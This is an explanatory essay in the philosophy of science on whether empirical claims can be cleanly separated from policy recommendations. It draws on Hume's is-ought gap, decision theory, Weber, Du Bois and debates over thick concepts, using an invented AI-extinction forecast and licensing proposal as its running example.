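# Whether empirical claims and policy recommendations can be cleanly separated

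## What is to be separated, and in what sense

People who turn to a scientist or another expert for advice often get two things in one answer: a report on how the world is and a view about what to do. Philosophers of science have argued for decades over whether anyone can pull the two apart, and whether it would be good to try. Take an invented example:

> There is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years, so governments should license the training of advanced AI.

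The first half is an empirical claim, a claim about how the world is, was or will be, including probabilities and forecasts. The second half is a policy recommendation, a claim that some person or body ought to take a stated action. The step from the first half to the second, marked by the word "so", relies on a value judgement, a judgement about what is good, bad, fair, acceptable or worth a sacrifice. Here the judgement is roughly that a 10% chance of extinction is bad enough to justify slowing research down and giving officials a new power over companies. The step also relies on further empirical claims, above all that licensing would lower the risk. Two people can agree on the 10% and share every value, yet disagree about licensing because one of them thinks the licences would not work.

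During the COVID-19 pandemic, the slogan "follow the science" blurred the distinction between empirical findings and value judgements. How much masks reduce transmission is an empirical matter, but The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, pointed out that American guidance on masks for vaccinated people also involved a trade-off between protection and a return to normal life. Governments with the same evidence about the Omicron variant chose very different policies, according to the BMJ's *We can't just follow the science* (2021).

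Elliott, in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, separates four uses of the word "value": standards for judging theories, causes that sway a scientist's decisions, beliefs about what is desirable, and the desirable things themselves. If a forecaster's gloomy temperament pushes an estimate up from 7% to 10%, the temperament is a value in the second sense, but in the third sense it is merely a bias. Elliott suspects that this ambiguity contributed to a published dispute, in which he took part, over whether values corrupt science. Arguments about policy advice mostly concern values in the third sense.

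Epistemic values are standards that people think serve the search for truth. The usual list comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Applying these values takes judgement because they conflict. For example, a researcher fitting a curve to data can choose a complicated function that follows the points closely or a simpler one that misses some of them. Philosophers tend to regard that sort of judgement as benign, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*. Non-epistemic values are moral, political, social or personal ones, such as welfare, liberty and fairness. Wanting a forecast about AI to fit the data is an epistemic concern, while wanting it to be high to help a bill through parliament is a non-epistemic one.

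The border between the two kinds is not sharp. Douglas objects in *Values in Science* that simplicity is a good guide to truth only where the world is simple. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes counting as epistemic whatever helps attain truth in the case at hand. That draws a clean line in principle, though a scientist in the middle of a project may not know which side of it a given standard falls on. The problem is limited, however, because few people would treat a concern for jobs as evidence for or against a forecast of extinction.

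### Why the same probability can support opposite advice

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has a compact way of showing what an empirical claim leaves out. It works with two kinds of number. A probability measures how likely something is, and theorists often read it as a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also mentions objective chance and the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. For the 10% figure the last reading is the most useful one, since it gives other people something to contest. A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is, by some stated set of values. The expected utility of an act A adds up the utilities U of its possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability given that act:

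EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. It works through two sets of utilities, which this report assigns to two walkers.

| | Wet | Dry, with umbrella | Dry, hands free | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First walker | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Second walker | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

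The first walker should take the umbrella and the second should leave it at home, although they agree on the forecast and rank the three outcomes in the same order. They differ in how much better they consider one outcome than another. The first places staying dry while carrying an umbrella halfway between the worst outcome and the best, while the second places it only a third of the way up. Taking the umbrella is the better choice when that fraction is larger than the chance of a dry day, which is 0.4.

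Licensing has the same structure, so knowing that everyone ranks extinction last isn't enough. The advice can also depend on how far below the other outcomes they place it and how much the costs of licensing matter. The formula also requires two probabilities of extinction, one with licensing and one without. The invented sentence gives only one figure and doesn't make clear which it is.

### Five steps from inquiry to advice

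Values can enter well before anyone recommends anything. The path to the licensing sentence has five steps:

1. Choosing the question. Somebody decided to ask about AI and extinction, when the same effort could have gone into AI and wages.
2. Choosing the measure. The forecast counts extinction within ten years. It could have counted deaths, or run to the end of the century.
3. Weighing the evidence. The forecaster sets data and arguments against one another and arrives at 10%.
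4. Reporting the result. The forecaster can publish the bare number, a range, or a phrase such as "a serious risk".
5. Recommending an action. Somebody concludes that governments should license training.

Almost everyone accepts a role for non-epistemic values in choosing the question and in recommending an action. People study what worries them or what a funder will pay for, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on objectivity counts this partly as a benefit, because it directs effort to problems society finds urgent. The entry uses a coarser list of four stages, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, and likewise places the dispute in the two middle stages, gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses. Elliott thinks that the physicist Percy Bridgman and the chemist Michael Polanyi may have held a stricter view, wanting pure science to choose even its topics on scientific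 promise alone.

The dispute over the middle steps does not cover every value that affects them. No party to the debate objects to the rule that researchers may not experiment on people without their consent, however much they would learn. The rule limits what evidence they can collect but does not determine what that evidence will show. Douglas contrasts this with a study of synthetic substances that might mimic oestrogen, in which the researchers used a strain of mouse known to be insensitive to oestrogen. In both cases, the choice of method rests on something other than the search for truth, but the choice of mice also all but guaranteed the study's negative result.

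### Three things "separable" can mean

In one sense, separability means that no recommendation follows logically from facts alone. Philosophers usually trace the point to David Hume. The Regulatory Review's *To End Science Denial, Admit That Policymaking Is Not All Science* (2021) illustrates it with a shooting. It is a fact that A will kill B by shooting, but concluding that A would do wrong to shoot also requires the premise that killing B is wrong. In ordinary life people leave such premises out because everybody present shares them. In an example from The Philosophers' Magazine's *should science lead*, a driver is on the way to a hotel when a friend who knows the area shouts "turn left" at a crossroads. It would be very odd for the driver to demand only the facts, because both of them want to reach the hotel and nothing else is at stake in the turn. Licensing is harder, because people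 who all want humanity to survive still disagree about what they would give up for a somewhat better chance of it.

Separability in reasoning is the claim that a person or research team can assess the facts without drawing on non-epistemic values. Institutional separability is the claim that one group of people can establish the facts and another can decide what to do about them.

Any of these kinds of separation can hold while another fails. Suppose a forecaster's dread of AI leads them to take the darker reading wherever the evidence is ambiguous, and they arrive at an estimate of 10%. Separation in reasoning has failed, but logical separation holds, since 10% still doesn't entail that governments should license anything. Now suppose a more detached researcher reaches 10% on the evidence alone, then writes a newspaper column calling for licences based on her own moral views. She kept her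 estimate separate from those views in her reasoning, although no institution separated the two. Or suppose a scientific panel supplies the number and a minister makes the decision, but the panel's members rounded up from 6% because they thought a missed danger worse than a false alarm. The institutional separation is in place, but the panel's number already includes a value judgement.

Britain relied on an institutional division of this kind during the pandemic. The Government Office for Science (2024) told the public inquiry that the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) existed to give advice, and that balancing competing considerations was the job of elected politicians. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the inquiry's report on political decision-making, likewise says that SAGE does not formulate policy. But according to the BBC's *How inquiry is exposing deep flaws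 in Covid decision-making*, media and commentators used SAGE's meeting papers to suggest that scientists were calling for action, when the group was only informing ministers. The division also requires ministers to state their aims, because advisers who do not know what ministers want to achieve will struggle to tell them which measures would achieve it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* lists the government's lack of clearly stated objectives among the constraints on SAGE's effectiveness.

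### The value-free ideal

Most of the philosophical argument concerns separation in reasoning. Its standard target is the value-free ideal, the view that non-epistemic values should not bear on how scientists assess evidence and justify findings. Douglas calls the name somewhat inaccurate, since the ideal allows epistemic values. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, sets out four restrictions that usually come with the ideal, and many objections fail because they overlook one of them.

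The ideal applies only to non-epistemic values, and only to genuinely scientific decisions, such as collecting data, choosing a model or assessing a hypothesis. It does not apply to the research agenda, the uses of the results or the ethical limits on experiments. It covers only value judgements that make a significant difference to the outcome, which excludes a case where a forecaster's fears move an estimate from 10% to 10.1%. Finally, it concerns what scientists could do in principle, so it is not refuted by the fact, long admitted by its defenders, that many scientists let their politics influence their work.

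In the licensing example, the ideal allows someone to study extinction out of love for humanity and to campaign for licences afterwards, as long as that love doesn't influence the 10% figure.

Dressel treats the ideal as two claims, that scientists should avoid such value judgements and that they can. The two are connected, because it makes little sense to require the impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the second claim the value-neutrality thesis, and allows that the ideal might still be useful if the thesis were false. Scientists could try to reduce the influence of their politics without expecting to remove it, much as a judge can try to be less partial. An argument that complete freedom from values is impossible therefore does not by itself show that scientists should stop trying.

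The ideal also has more than one version, and an objection that defeats one may not apply to another. Elliott reports that Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga, two recent defenders, apply it only to scientific inference and not to the interpretation of concepts. Others take it to ban only scientists' personal values, so a forecaster who used the public's values to settle a doubtful point would not violate it.

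Elliott writes in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* that most specialists now reject the value-free ideal in its traditional form, though he also notes renewed interest in weaker versions. Four positions matter most for policy advice. Defenders of strict separation hold that experts can and should report facts or probabilities independently of their moral and political preferences, and leave the decisions to others. Critics who start from language point to thick concepts, words such as "safe" or "cruel" that seem to describe and evaluate at once, and doubt that anyone can state the findings people care about in neutral terms. The argument from inductive risk is that evidence never settles a claim completely, so scientists have to judge how much is enough by considering how bad it would be to accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one. A fourth position is that values enter through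 the choice of what to measure. Accurate counts of deaths and of life-years lost can favour different policies, and accuracy cannot settle which of them to use.

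## The case for strict separation

Defenders of strict separation draw on logic, decision theory and politics. The logical argument is that findings alone never yield a recommendation like the one about licensing, because somebody has to add a premise about what is good or which trade-offs are worth making. Decision theory provides a way to keep that premise separate from the probabilities. The political argument is about who should supply the premise.

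### From "is" to "ought"

In the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complains that in every system of morality he has met, the author starts by reasoning in the ordinary way, proving that God exists or observing how people behave, and every sentence has an "is" or an "is not". Then suddenly every sentence has an "ought" or an "ought not". Hume thinks this change is easy to miss but very important. He argues that an "ought" expresses a new relation, so the author should explain how it can follow from statements that contain no "ought".

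The licensing sentence makes this move at the word "so". Here is one way to fill the gap, with an invented figure for what licensing would achieve:

1. Without licensing, there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years.
2. Licensing would cut that chance to 5%, at the price of slower research and more power for officials.
3. Governments ought to adopt any measure that brings a cut of that size at that price.
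4. Therefore, governments ought to license the training of advanced AI.

The fourth line follows from the first three, but not from the first two alone. Writing line 3 down also makes it easier to criticise. It is too strong as written, because two measures might each bring the same cut and governments would hardly need both.

Pigden (1989) recounts in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* that the logician Arthur Prior made the same point about religious ethics in a 1949 book. "God commands it" does not entail "I ought to do it" without the further premise that people ought to do what God commands, which is itself a moral principle.

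Accepting this doesn't commit anyone to scepticism about morality. Someone can think line 3 is as true as anything in physics and still accept that the argument has to include it. Just before the passage, Hume argues that someone who examines a wilful murder finds passions, motives and thoughts, but doesn't find the vice until they look inward and find a feeling of disapproval. Some philosophers have read the remark about "ought" as part of that theory. Pigden thinks it stands on its own, and points out that Thomas Reid readily accepted it even though he thought moral judgements describe something.

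In 1960 Prior, who had changed his mind, published an apparent counterexample to Hume's rule. Any statement entails an either/or statement that contains it, so the fact that tea-drinking is common in England entails the mixed sentence "either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be ..." If the mixed sentence is a moral claim, Prior has derived a moral claim from a fact about tea. If it isn't, it can be combined with the statement that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, which is false but plainly factual. Together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, so a moral conclusion follows from two non-moral premises.

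Pigden replied that the moral words in Prior's first inference could be replaced by any others without making it invalid. By Prior's method, the popularity of tea in England also entails that either tea is popular there or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, but we learn nothing about hedgehogs from this. In *Barriers to Entailment* (2025), a review of a book by the philosopher Gillian Russell, Pigden acknowledges a weakness in this reply. It works only if "ought" is not a logical word like "not" or "all", so Pigden has to deny that there is a genuine logic of obligation.

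Russell's own solution allows for such a logic. In the standard version, a model consists of a set of possible worlds, the facts in each of them, and a list of which worlds are ideal. "X ought to happen" is true when X happens in every ideal world. Russell, in *How to Prove Hume’s Law*, holds all the facts in a model fixed and changes only the list of ideal worlds. "Tea-drinking is common in England" keeps its truth value through any such change, while "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" can go from true to false. A sentence is normative, on this definition, if in at least one model a change of ideals can turn it from true to false. Otherwise it is descriptive. The same test applies to a set of premises taken together. Russell then proves a theorem:

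Descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if the conclusion is true under every choice of ideals in every model where the premises are true.

The proof starts with a model in which the premises are true and a change of ideals makes the conclusion false. Because the premises are descriptive, they stay true when the ideals change. The changed model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

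Both halves of Prior's dilemma now have an answer. The mixed sentence is normative, because its truth depends on the ideals in a model where tea-drinking isn't common in England. But Prior's first inference falls under the "unless" clause, because no change of ideals can make the mixed sentence false once tea-drinking is common in England. In the second inference, the two premises are normative when taken together. They can both be true only if all New Zealanders ought to be shot, and a change of ideals can make that false.

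The "unless" clause is a large concession, since it allows descriptive premises to entail a normative conclusion. They do so exactly when the facts make the conclusion true whatever anyone's ideals are. The licensing argument doesn't meet this condition, because people with different ideals can accept lines 1 and 2 and still disagree about line 4.

Some of the exceptions matter more than Prior's. If "ought" implies "can", then "they cannot do it" entails "it is not the case that they ought to do it". Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, makes a related objection, that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", and concludes that Hume's rule in its usual form is false. Russell's clause covers both cases. If licensing happens in no possible world, it happens in no ideal one, whichever worlds count as ideal. An engineer who proved that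 no government could possibly operate a licensing scheme would therefore defeat the recommendation with facts alone. Proving that the scheme would be very expensive isn't enough, because somebody still has to judge whether it is worth the money.

In *Barriers to entailment* (2023), the book Pigden reviewed, Russell proves Hume's rule alongside four similar barriers and argues that the case for it is as strong as the case for the others. One of the others is that no conclusion about the future follows from premises about the past and present. So nothing in the record of AI to date entails that AI will cause extinction, or that it won't. A forecaster also needs a bridging premise about how the future will resemble the past. Pigden takes this parallel to show that Hume's rule doesn't support the idea that value judgements are neither true nor false. Nobody says that about claims concerning the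 future, which face a similar barrier.

The theorem therefore shows that a recommendation such as line 4 needs a value premise somewhere, but not that lines 1 and 2 are free of values. Even if dread pushed the forecaster's estimate up to 10%, line 1 would still pass Russell's test, because the test concerns what would make a sentence true, not why anyone believes it. The logic also assumes that no change of ideals affects its simplest sentences, so anyone who translates "this system is safe" into such a sentence has already decided that it describes rather than evaluates.

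### Probabilities from one person, utilities from another

The economist Jacques Drèze mentions a common view that medical treatment decisions should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities. A surgeon knows better how often an operation fails, while the patient knows better what it would be like to give up playing the violin. The expected-utility formula lets them pool what they know, because probabilities and utilities enter it as separate numbers.

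Strict separation extends this arrangement to public policy. Suppose two members of parliament, Ada and Ben, accept both of the forecaster's figures, a 10% chance of extinction without licensing and 5% with it. Both assign a utility of 0 to extinction and 100 to survival without licensing. Ada thinks licensing would be a minor nuisance, so she assigns 98 to survival with licensing. Ben cares more about research and about limiting officials' power, so he assigns it 90.

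| | Extinction | Survival | Expected utility for Ada | Expected utility for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License | 5% chance, utility 0 | 95% chance, utility 98 (Ada) or 90 (Ben) | 93.1 | 85.5 |
| Do not license | 10% chance, utility 0 | 90% chance, utility 100 | 90 | 90 |

Ada should vote for licensing and Ben against it. Some algebra shows exactly where they part. Let p₀ be the chance of extinction without licensing, p₁ the chance with it, and c the cost of licensing as a fraction of the distance between extinction and unlicensed survival. Licensing has the higher expected utility when

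c < (p₀ − p₁) / (1 − p₁)

Only probabilities appear on the right, and the left is a pure matter of value. With the forecaster's figures the right-hand side is about 5.3%. Ada's cost is 2% and Ben's is 10%. If a new study found that licensing would reduce the risk only to 9%, the right-hand side would drop to about 1.1%, and Ada ought to switch sides without any change in her values. The forecaster has expert knowledge about p₀ and p₁ but no special authority over c. (The economist Charles Jones has built a fuller model of AI risk that trades economic growth against the chance of extinction.)

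The choice of 0 and 100 as end points makes no difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, anyone may multiply a person's utilities by a positive number and add a constant, and the new numbers will represent the same preferences. The fraction c does not change, because it is a ratio of differences. But because each person's scale is arbitrary, one person's utilities cannot be compared with another's without further assumptions. Ada's 98 and Ben's 90 do not show that licensing would hurt Ben more, so nobody can just add their numbers to find what parliament as a whole should want. Someone has to decide whose values count and for how much, and probabilities cannot settle that.

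Much of the clean separation comes from how decision theorists set up the problem. In the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 version, people have beliefs about states, which are features of the world outside their control, and desires about outcomes. Licensing AI can fit this framework even though it changes the chance of extinction, if the states describe what would happen with and without licensing. There is a 5% chance that AI is lethal whatever governments do, a 5% chance that it is lethal only if they do not license it, and a 90% chance that it is harmless either way. These probabilities do not depend on how parliament votes, and dividing the possibilities this way leaves the expected utilities in the table unchanged.

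The formula also assumes that people's estimates of how likely something is don't depend on how much they want or fear it. The arithmetic doesn't enforce this, since an optimist can enter a hopeful number for p₀ and still get a result. Keeping the two apart matters because anyone who lets values influence the probability counts them twice. Suppose the forecaster privately believes that p₀ is 10% but reports 15% because extinction would be so terrible. Ben had already allowed for that when he placed extinction at the bottom of his scale. With the inflated figure, the expected utility of not licensing falls to 85, just below that of licensing, which is still 85.5. Ben now votes for a law that he would oppose given his own values and the honest forecast, and he has no way of knowing it.

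Savage hoped to show something stronger, that an observer can recover both a person's probabilities and their utilities from choices alone. If you would rather win a prize on heads than on tails, you presumably think heads is more likely. This inference assumes the prize is worth the same to you however the coin lands. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) explains that without this assumption, an observer can match the same choices to any probabilities that give every state more than zero, by changing the utilities to compensate. For example, someone who is indifferent between winning the prize if an event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen seems to give the event a probability of one half. But the same choice fits a probability of one third if the prize is worth twice as much to them when the event happens.

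Extinction is an extreme case of this. Nobody can spend the winnings from a bet that humanity will die out, so an observer can't infer from a person's refusal to bet on it how likely they think it is. Drèze shows that an observer can sometimes infer the two numbers separately from people's choices, if those people can influence the events or wait for new information. A sailor who has to cross the Atlantic with a storm nearby might take on extra crew or wait for tomorrow's forecast, and an observer could learn more from that choice than from a bet on the storm. Drèze concedes that the full conditions are unlikely to hold in most situations.

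This weakens Savage's programme more than it weakens the case for separation. A doctor doesn't have to infer her own probabilities from her bets, and she can tell the patient what they are. Baccelli quotes the decision theorist Robert Nau, who concludes that probability makes sense only as a basic notion, which people reveal through what they say. But defenders of separation do have to concede that choices don't prove that people have two independent sets of numbers. Advisers can therefore try to keep to the division of labour, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether they have.

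### Who should do the weighing

When the forecast is inflated, Ben loses a decision that was his to make. The sociologist Max Weber made a similar complaint about German professors. In *Science as a Vocation*, a 1917 lecture in Munich, he objected to teachers who preached politics from the lectern, where students had to listen and could not answer back. A professor who wanted to campaign could do it at a public meeting, where anyone could object. Weber wrote a good deal of political journalism himself, so he was not asking scholars to give up their opinions.

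Weber's deeper reason was that science cannot settle which ultimate values to live by. Scientists can tell people what means would achieve a goal, what side effects to expect, and whether two of their commitments conflict. On his view, an adviser could properly tell parliament how licensing would affect the risk and the pace of research. If a minister said that survival comes before everything but had opposed every precaution that costs money, the adviser could also point out the conflict. But the adviser would have no more authority than any other citizen to decide whether a precaution is worth the money.

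Weber, too, allowed researchers to choose questions based on their values. In a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, he argued that reality is endless and that people study the parts that matter to them. But he thought the answer to a question should hold for everyone, including people who find the question pointless. He also wanted writers to make clear to readers, and to themselves, where the researcher stops speaking and the person with political aims begins. The complaint about the lectern applies less well to parliaments, which can call other experts and argue with them. It has more force where members cannot follow the technical reasoning and have to accept the number.

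W. E. B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and historian, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Bright (2017), in *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, notes that Du Bois sometimes suggested, against Weber, that social science could discover moral facts. Du Bois's case for separation therefore depends on the purpose of science rather than on a gap between facts and values.

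In an 1898 essay on the study of Black Americans, Du Bois distinguished two aims of science. The mediate aim is to guide reform, which is why society supports research. The immediate aim, which should occupy researchers while they work, is only to find the truth. He thought that researchers who make reform their immediate aim tend to fail at both. As Bright reads him, researchers should not require more or less evidence before publishing a result because of what they expect to happen when people hear it.

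Du Bois's argument was partly about trust. He expected Southerners of both races to suspect that any study of Black life had a scheme behind it, such as deporting Black people to Africa. Without public trust, he argued, researchers could not do the work, and in a democracy nobody could act on the results. He also believed that motives other than finding the truth made for bad scholarship. His main example was the historians of the American Civil War and its aftermath, many of whom wrote to reconcile North and South and to steer policy, and some of whom denied that slavery had much to do with secession. He sympathised with the Black historians who answered them, but thought that partisanship had harmed their work too.

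Bright does not think all of this holds up. Philosophers such as Helen Longino and Philip Kitcher have since argued that a research community with varied values may get closer to the truth than one made up of pure truth-seekers. Longino's reason is that claims gain support by surviving criticism from many points of view. But more accurate results are of little use for guiding policy if the public refuses to believe them, so the argument from trust still holds if people really do distrust researchers who have political motives. Bright finds that Du Bois never adequately showed this, and some recent work casts doubt on it, but unlike most premises in this debate, it could be tested with a survey.

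An adviser worried only about trust could appear neutral while secretly adjusting the findings. Du Bois thought the truth would eventually come out and destroy that trust. But Bright draws a better answer from Du Bois's writings on democracy. Du Bois defended votes for women because no man, however well-meaning, can know what women want as well as they do. He thought governments decide best when many people apply their experience to the same body of established knowledge. A scientist who withholds a hypothesis because it might do harm replaces all that experience with one person's. If the evidence on AI were compatible with anything from 2% to 15%, a follower of Du Bois would publish the whole range and let the public decide how much caution it calls for.

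Douglas disagrees with Du Bois mainly about who is competent to judge the consequences of error. She believes that scientists are often best qualified to do this in their own field, while Du Bois usually trusted the public, though in places he gave the job to philosophers or "seers". According to Bright, a small difference over who can sift technical evidence leads the two to opposite views of the value-free ideal. A defender of Du Bois should admit that many citizens may not know what to make of a range from 2% to 15% without further guidance.

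Late in life, Du Bois himself had doubts. In a memoir he recalled situations that "shrieked" for action before anybody could prepare a proper study, and he compared himself to an engineer forced to build a bridge before testing the materials. Bright takes him to mean that when delay is dangerous, a researcher may accept a hypothesis on less evidence than usual. Many people who worry about AI would say they face the same situation. But Du Bois could use expected utility to act without lowering his standards of evidence, because the calculation needs only a probability. A government that considers a 10% chance of extinction intolerable can act at once, while the forecaster keeps reporting 10%. In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that scientists only assign probabilities to hypotheses and never accept them.

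## Words that describe and evaluate at once

Jeffrey's proposal assumes that someone can state a hypothesis in neutral words before assigning it a probability. "AI causes human extinction" meets that condition fairly well, because people with opposite values would mean the same event by it. Many other questions that people bring to experts do not, such as whether a drug is safe, whether a prison regime is cruel, or whether a reform has improved children's well-being. The answers seem to describe and evaluate at once. If nobody can isolate the description, the attempt to separate empirical claims from policy recommendations fails before anyone has weighed the evidence.

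Bernard Williams called concepts that both describe and evaluate "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that, in his view, facts about the world guide their use, and their use often gives someone a reason to act. If a child pulls the legs off a spider for fun, the facts make "cruel" the right word, and the cruelty is a reason to stop. Thin concepts, such as good, wrong and ought, evaluate without describing much. Someone who hears only that an act was wrong doesn't know whether it was a theft or a broken promise.

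The philosopher Hilary Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, imagines someone asking what their child's teacher is like. Someone who answers "he is very cruel" criticises him both as a teacher and as a man, without needing to add that he is a bad teacher or a bad man. But a historian can also use the word to help explain events, by writing that a regime's cruelties provoked several rebellions.

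### What Putnam claims

Putnam's best-known claim is that a distinction is not a dichotomy. Ordinary distinctions have a limited range, and nobody is surprised when they don't apply. A dichotomy is supposed to put every meaningful statement on one side or the other. Putnam modeled his argument on W. V. Quine's 1951 attack on the division between statements that are true by definition, like "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that report facts. Quine thought scientific theories mix convention and fact too thoroughly for anyone to sort them sentence by sentence. He compared inherited knowledge to a grey fabric, black with fact and white with convention. The economist Vivian Walsh added that, for all Quine's opponents could show, the fabric might be red with values as well.

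Putnam mainly wants to defeat the idea that value judgements lie beyond rational argument. *Dichotomies and Artifacts* (Nubiola, 2007) quotes his complaint that the fact-value dichotomy works in practice as a "discussion-stopper". He does not object to a modest distinction between ethical and other judgements where it is useful. *Putnam's Alethic Pluralism and the Fact-Value Dichotomy* (Salis) argues that Putnam needs such a distinction himself. In later work, he held that "the frog is on the log" is true by corresponding to the facts, while "the death penalty is wrong" is true in some other way, and this requires telling the two sorts of statement apart. An adviser who keeps a forecast separate from a recommendation needs only the modest distinction.

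Putnam also claims that science depends on epistemic values such as coherence and simplicity, and that nobody can justify these values without already relying on them. A researcher who checks the historical record to see whether simple theories have done better than complicated ones has to use the same values to decide which records to trust. Putnam admits that this is circular but considers it justification enough for most of us. His argument doesn't refute the value-free ideal, which already allowed epistemic values. Dall'Agnol (2013), in *Disentangling Facts and Values*, agrees with Putnam about science but points out that the argument doesn't show that every value is tied to facts.

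Putnam's claim about thick words is a more serious challenge to strict separation. He denies that the meaning of "cruel" can be divided into a neutral description and a negative attitude. If it could, experts could report the description and leave the attitude to everyone else.

### Can anyone take "cruel" apart?

Philippa Foot started much of this dispute in 1958 with the word "rude". She argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must accept that it is rude. Calling something rude condemns it, so a condemnation seems to follow from a plain fact, contrary to Hume's rule. The usual reply applies the same pattern to "lewd", a word that many people reject. "This is an overt sexual display" would entail "this is lewd", and therefore "this is bad in a way". But people can consistently accept the first statement and see nothing bad in the display.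 At most they must accept that it is lewd in some neutral sense, and the same should then hold for "rude". The encyclopedia does not regard this reply as decisive, because someone who admits the display but refuses to call it lewd may be like someone who admits that a fruit is a dried plum but refuses to call it a prune.

R. M. Hare, Foot's main opponent, thought that "rude" can work as a plain description. He borrowed a story about two schoolboys, one of whom spat in the other's face and got punched in return. The teacher called the punch rude, and the boy who had thrown it conceded to his opponent with a grin that it was. Hare concluded that people can agree that an act fits the description "rude" without condemning it. Putnam's good reply is that the boy may have thought that rudeness counted against the punch but that the spitting outweighed it. The remark that rudeness is sometimes right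 is worth making only because rudeness normally counts against an act. Going to a restaurant normally has nothing to count against it, so nobody bothers to say that it is sometimes right.

Hare seems to have favoured analysing "cruel" into two parts, a description and an attitude. Putnam, quoted in Mises Wire, replies that nobody can say what the descriptive part is on its own. "Causes pain" is too broad, since dentists cause pain without being cruel. "Causes pain for no good reason" is closer, but the word "good" is itself evaluative.

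John McDowell offered an argument for why such attempts fail. In outline, with "lewd" as the example:

1. If "lewd" splits into an attitude and a neutral description that fits exactly the same things, an outsider could learn to pick out those things without understanding what anyone has against them.
2. No outsider could do that.
3. Therefore "lewd" does not split in this way.

The second step depends on new cases. An outsider who has memorised a list of past examples still has to decide whether the word applies to a nude statue, a dance or a medical diagram. If only a shared moral concern connects the examples, studying their physical features will not help.

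Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka accept the second step and reject the first. They suggest that "distributively just" means roughly "good, because of some features of how the goods are shared out". This definition has a neutral part, about how people share things out, and an evaluative part, the word "good". Because it doesn't list the features, an outsider still couldn't apply the term without knowing which ones make a distribution good. McDowell's argument therefore rules out a neutral description that settles by itself what the word applies to, but a word's meaning may have separate neutral and evaluative parts without such a description.

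Simon Blackburn has a moral reason for wanting to separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of such words. He says that men who call adult women "cute" are responding with admiration or desire to an infantile and unthreatening appearance. He thinks nobody could criticise this response without first separating the appearance from the admiration. Defenders of inseparability can reply that critics of the response only need to describe the appearance roughly and deny that it deserves admiration in an adult.

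Elstein and Hurka's analysis helps an expert adviser less than it first seems to, because on their account an economist who reports that a tax system distributes income justly must have judged which features make a distribution good, or taken that judgement from someone else. Experts can take the judgement from someone else, however. McDowell's outsider fails because he lacks understanding, and people can understand a moral concern that they do not share. An anthropologist could learn to predict what a village will call lewd without disapproving of any of it. Nubiola discusses a similar example from the philosopher Christopher Hookway. Nobody can use the word "lamp" properly without knowing what lamps are for, yet someone who prefers the dark can still count the lamps in a room. An expert can likewise report what counts as cruel under a treaty or in a community, provided the expert names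 the standard.

McDowell's argument also concerns a general formula that would cover every lewd or cruel act, but advisers often need to describe only one case. A historian who wants to avoid "cruel" can write that the king blinded 300 prisoners after they had surrendered. This gives readers what they need to judge him, though it does not define cruelty. Dall'Agnol describes a real dispute over a baby born at 23 weeks with a fatal intestinal disease. Doctors stopped feeding her, and her parents, who were hoping for a miracle, went to court. She died the night before the hearing. Dall'Agnol imagines one person calling it cruel to let her die and a member of the medical team disagreeing, though both accept the diagnosis. He thinks the case counts against Putnam. It shows that a court could hear the facts without the word "cruel", though not that the word has a neutral equivalent.

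Charles Stevenson would have called this a disagreement in attitude rather than in belief. He thought moral disputes typically contain both, and wanted to separate them so that people could see which part evidence might resolve, as Faerna (2008) explains in *Moral Disagreement and the “Fact/Value Entanglement”*. Faerna accepts that facts and values are entangled, but finds it hard to say what difference this makes in practice when two communities share no standards. On Putnam's account, as on Stevenson's, reason seems to bring such communities only part of the way to agreement, though Putnam refuses to call any ethical dispute rationally irresolvable.

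### Whether the word contains the verdict

Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, questions an assumption that many of these philosophers share. He argues that people usually convey an evaluation when they use a thick word, but that the evaluation isn't part of the word's meaning. Similarly, "Gerald asked three questions" suggests that he asked exactly three, but the sentence is still true if he asked four.

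His evidence that the evaluation isn't part of these words' meaning comes from how people use words whose values they reject. Someone who sees nothing admirable in sexual restraint will avoid saying "Isolde is chaste". But they will also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?", although neither sentence says that she is. If "Isolde is chaste" asserted praise, denying the sentence or turning it into a question should remove the praise. Speakers can also cancel the evaluation. A visitor might say that the carnival was fun but wasn't lewd, and that he hopes it will be lewd next year. Some evidence goes against him, however. "Making fun of an insecure person is cruel, and not bad in any way" sounds like a contradiction, as it should if badness is part of the meaning of "cruel".

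In defense of the standard view, Brent Kyle suggests that people avoid saying "Isolde isn't chaste" because it hints that she is unchaste, and avoid asking whether she is chaste because that implies she might be. The dispute is unresolved, and speakers differ on how odd some of the examples sound.

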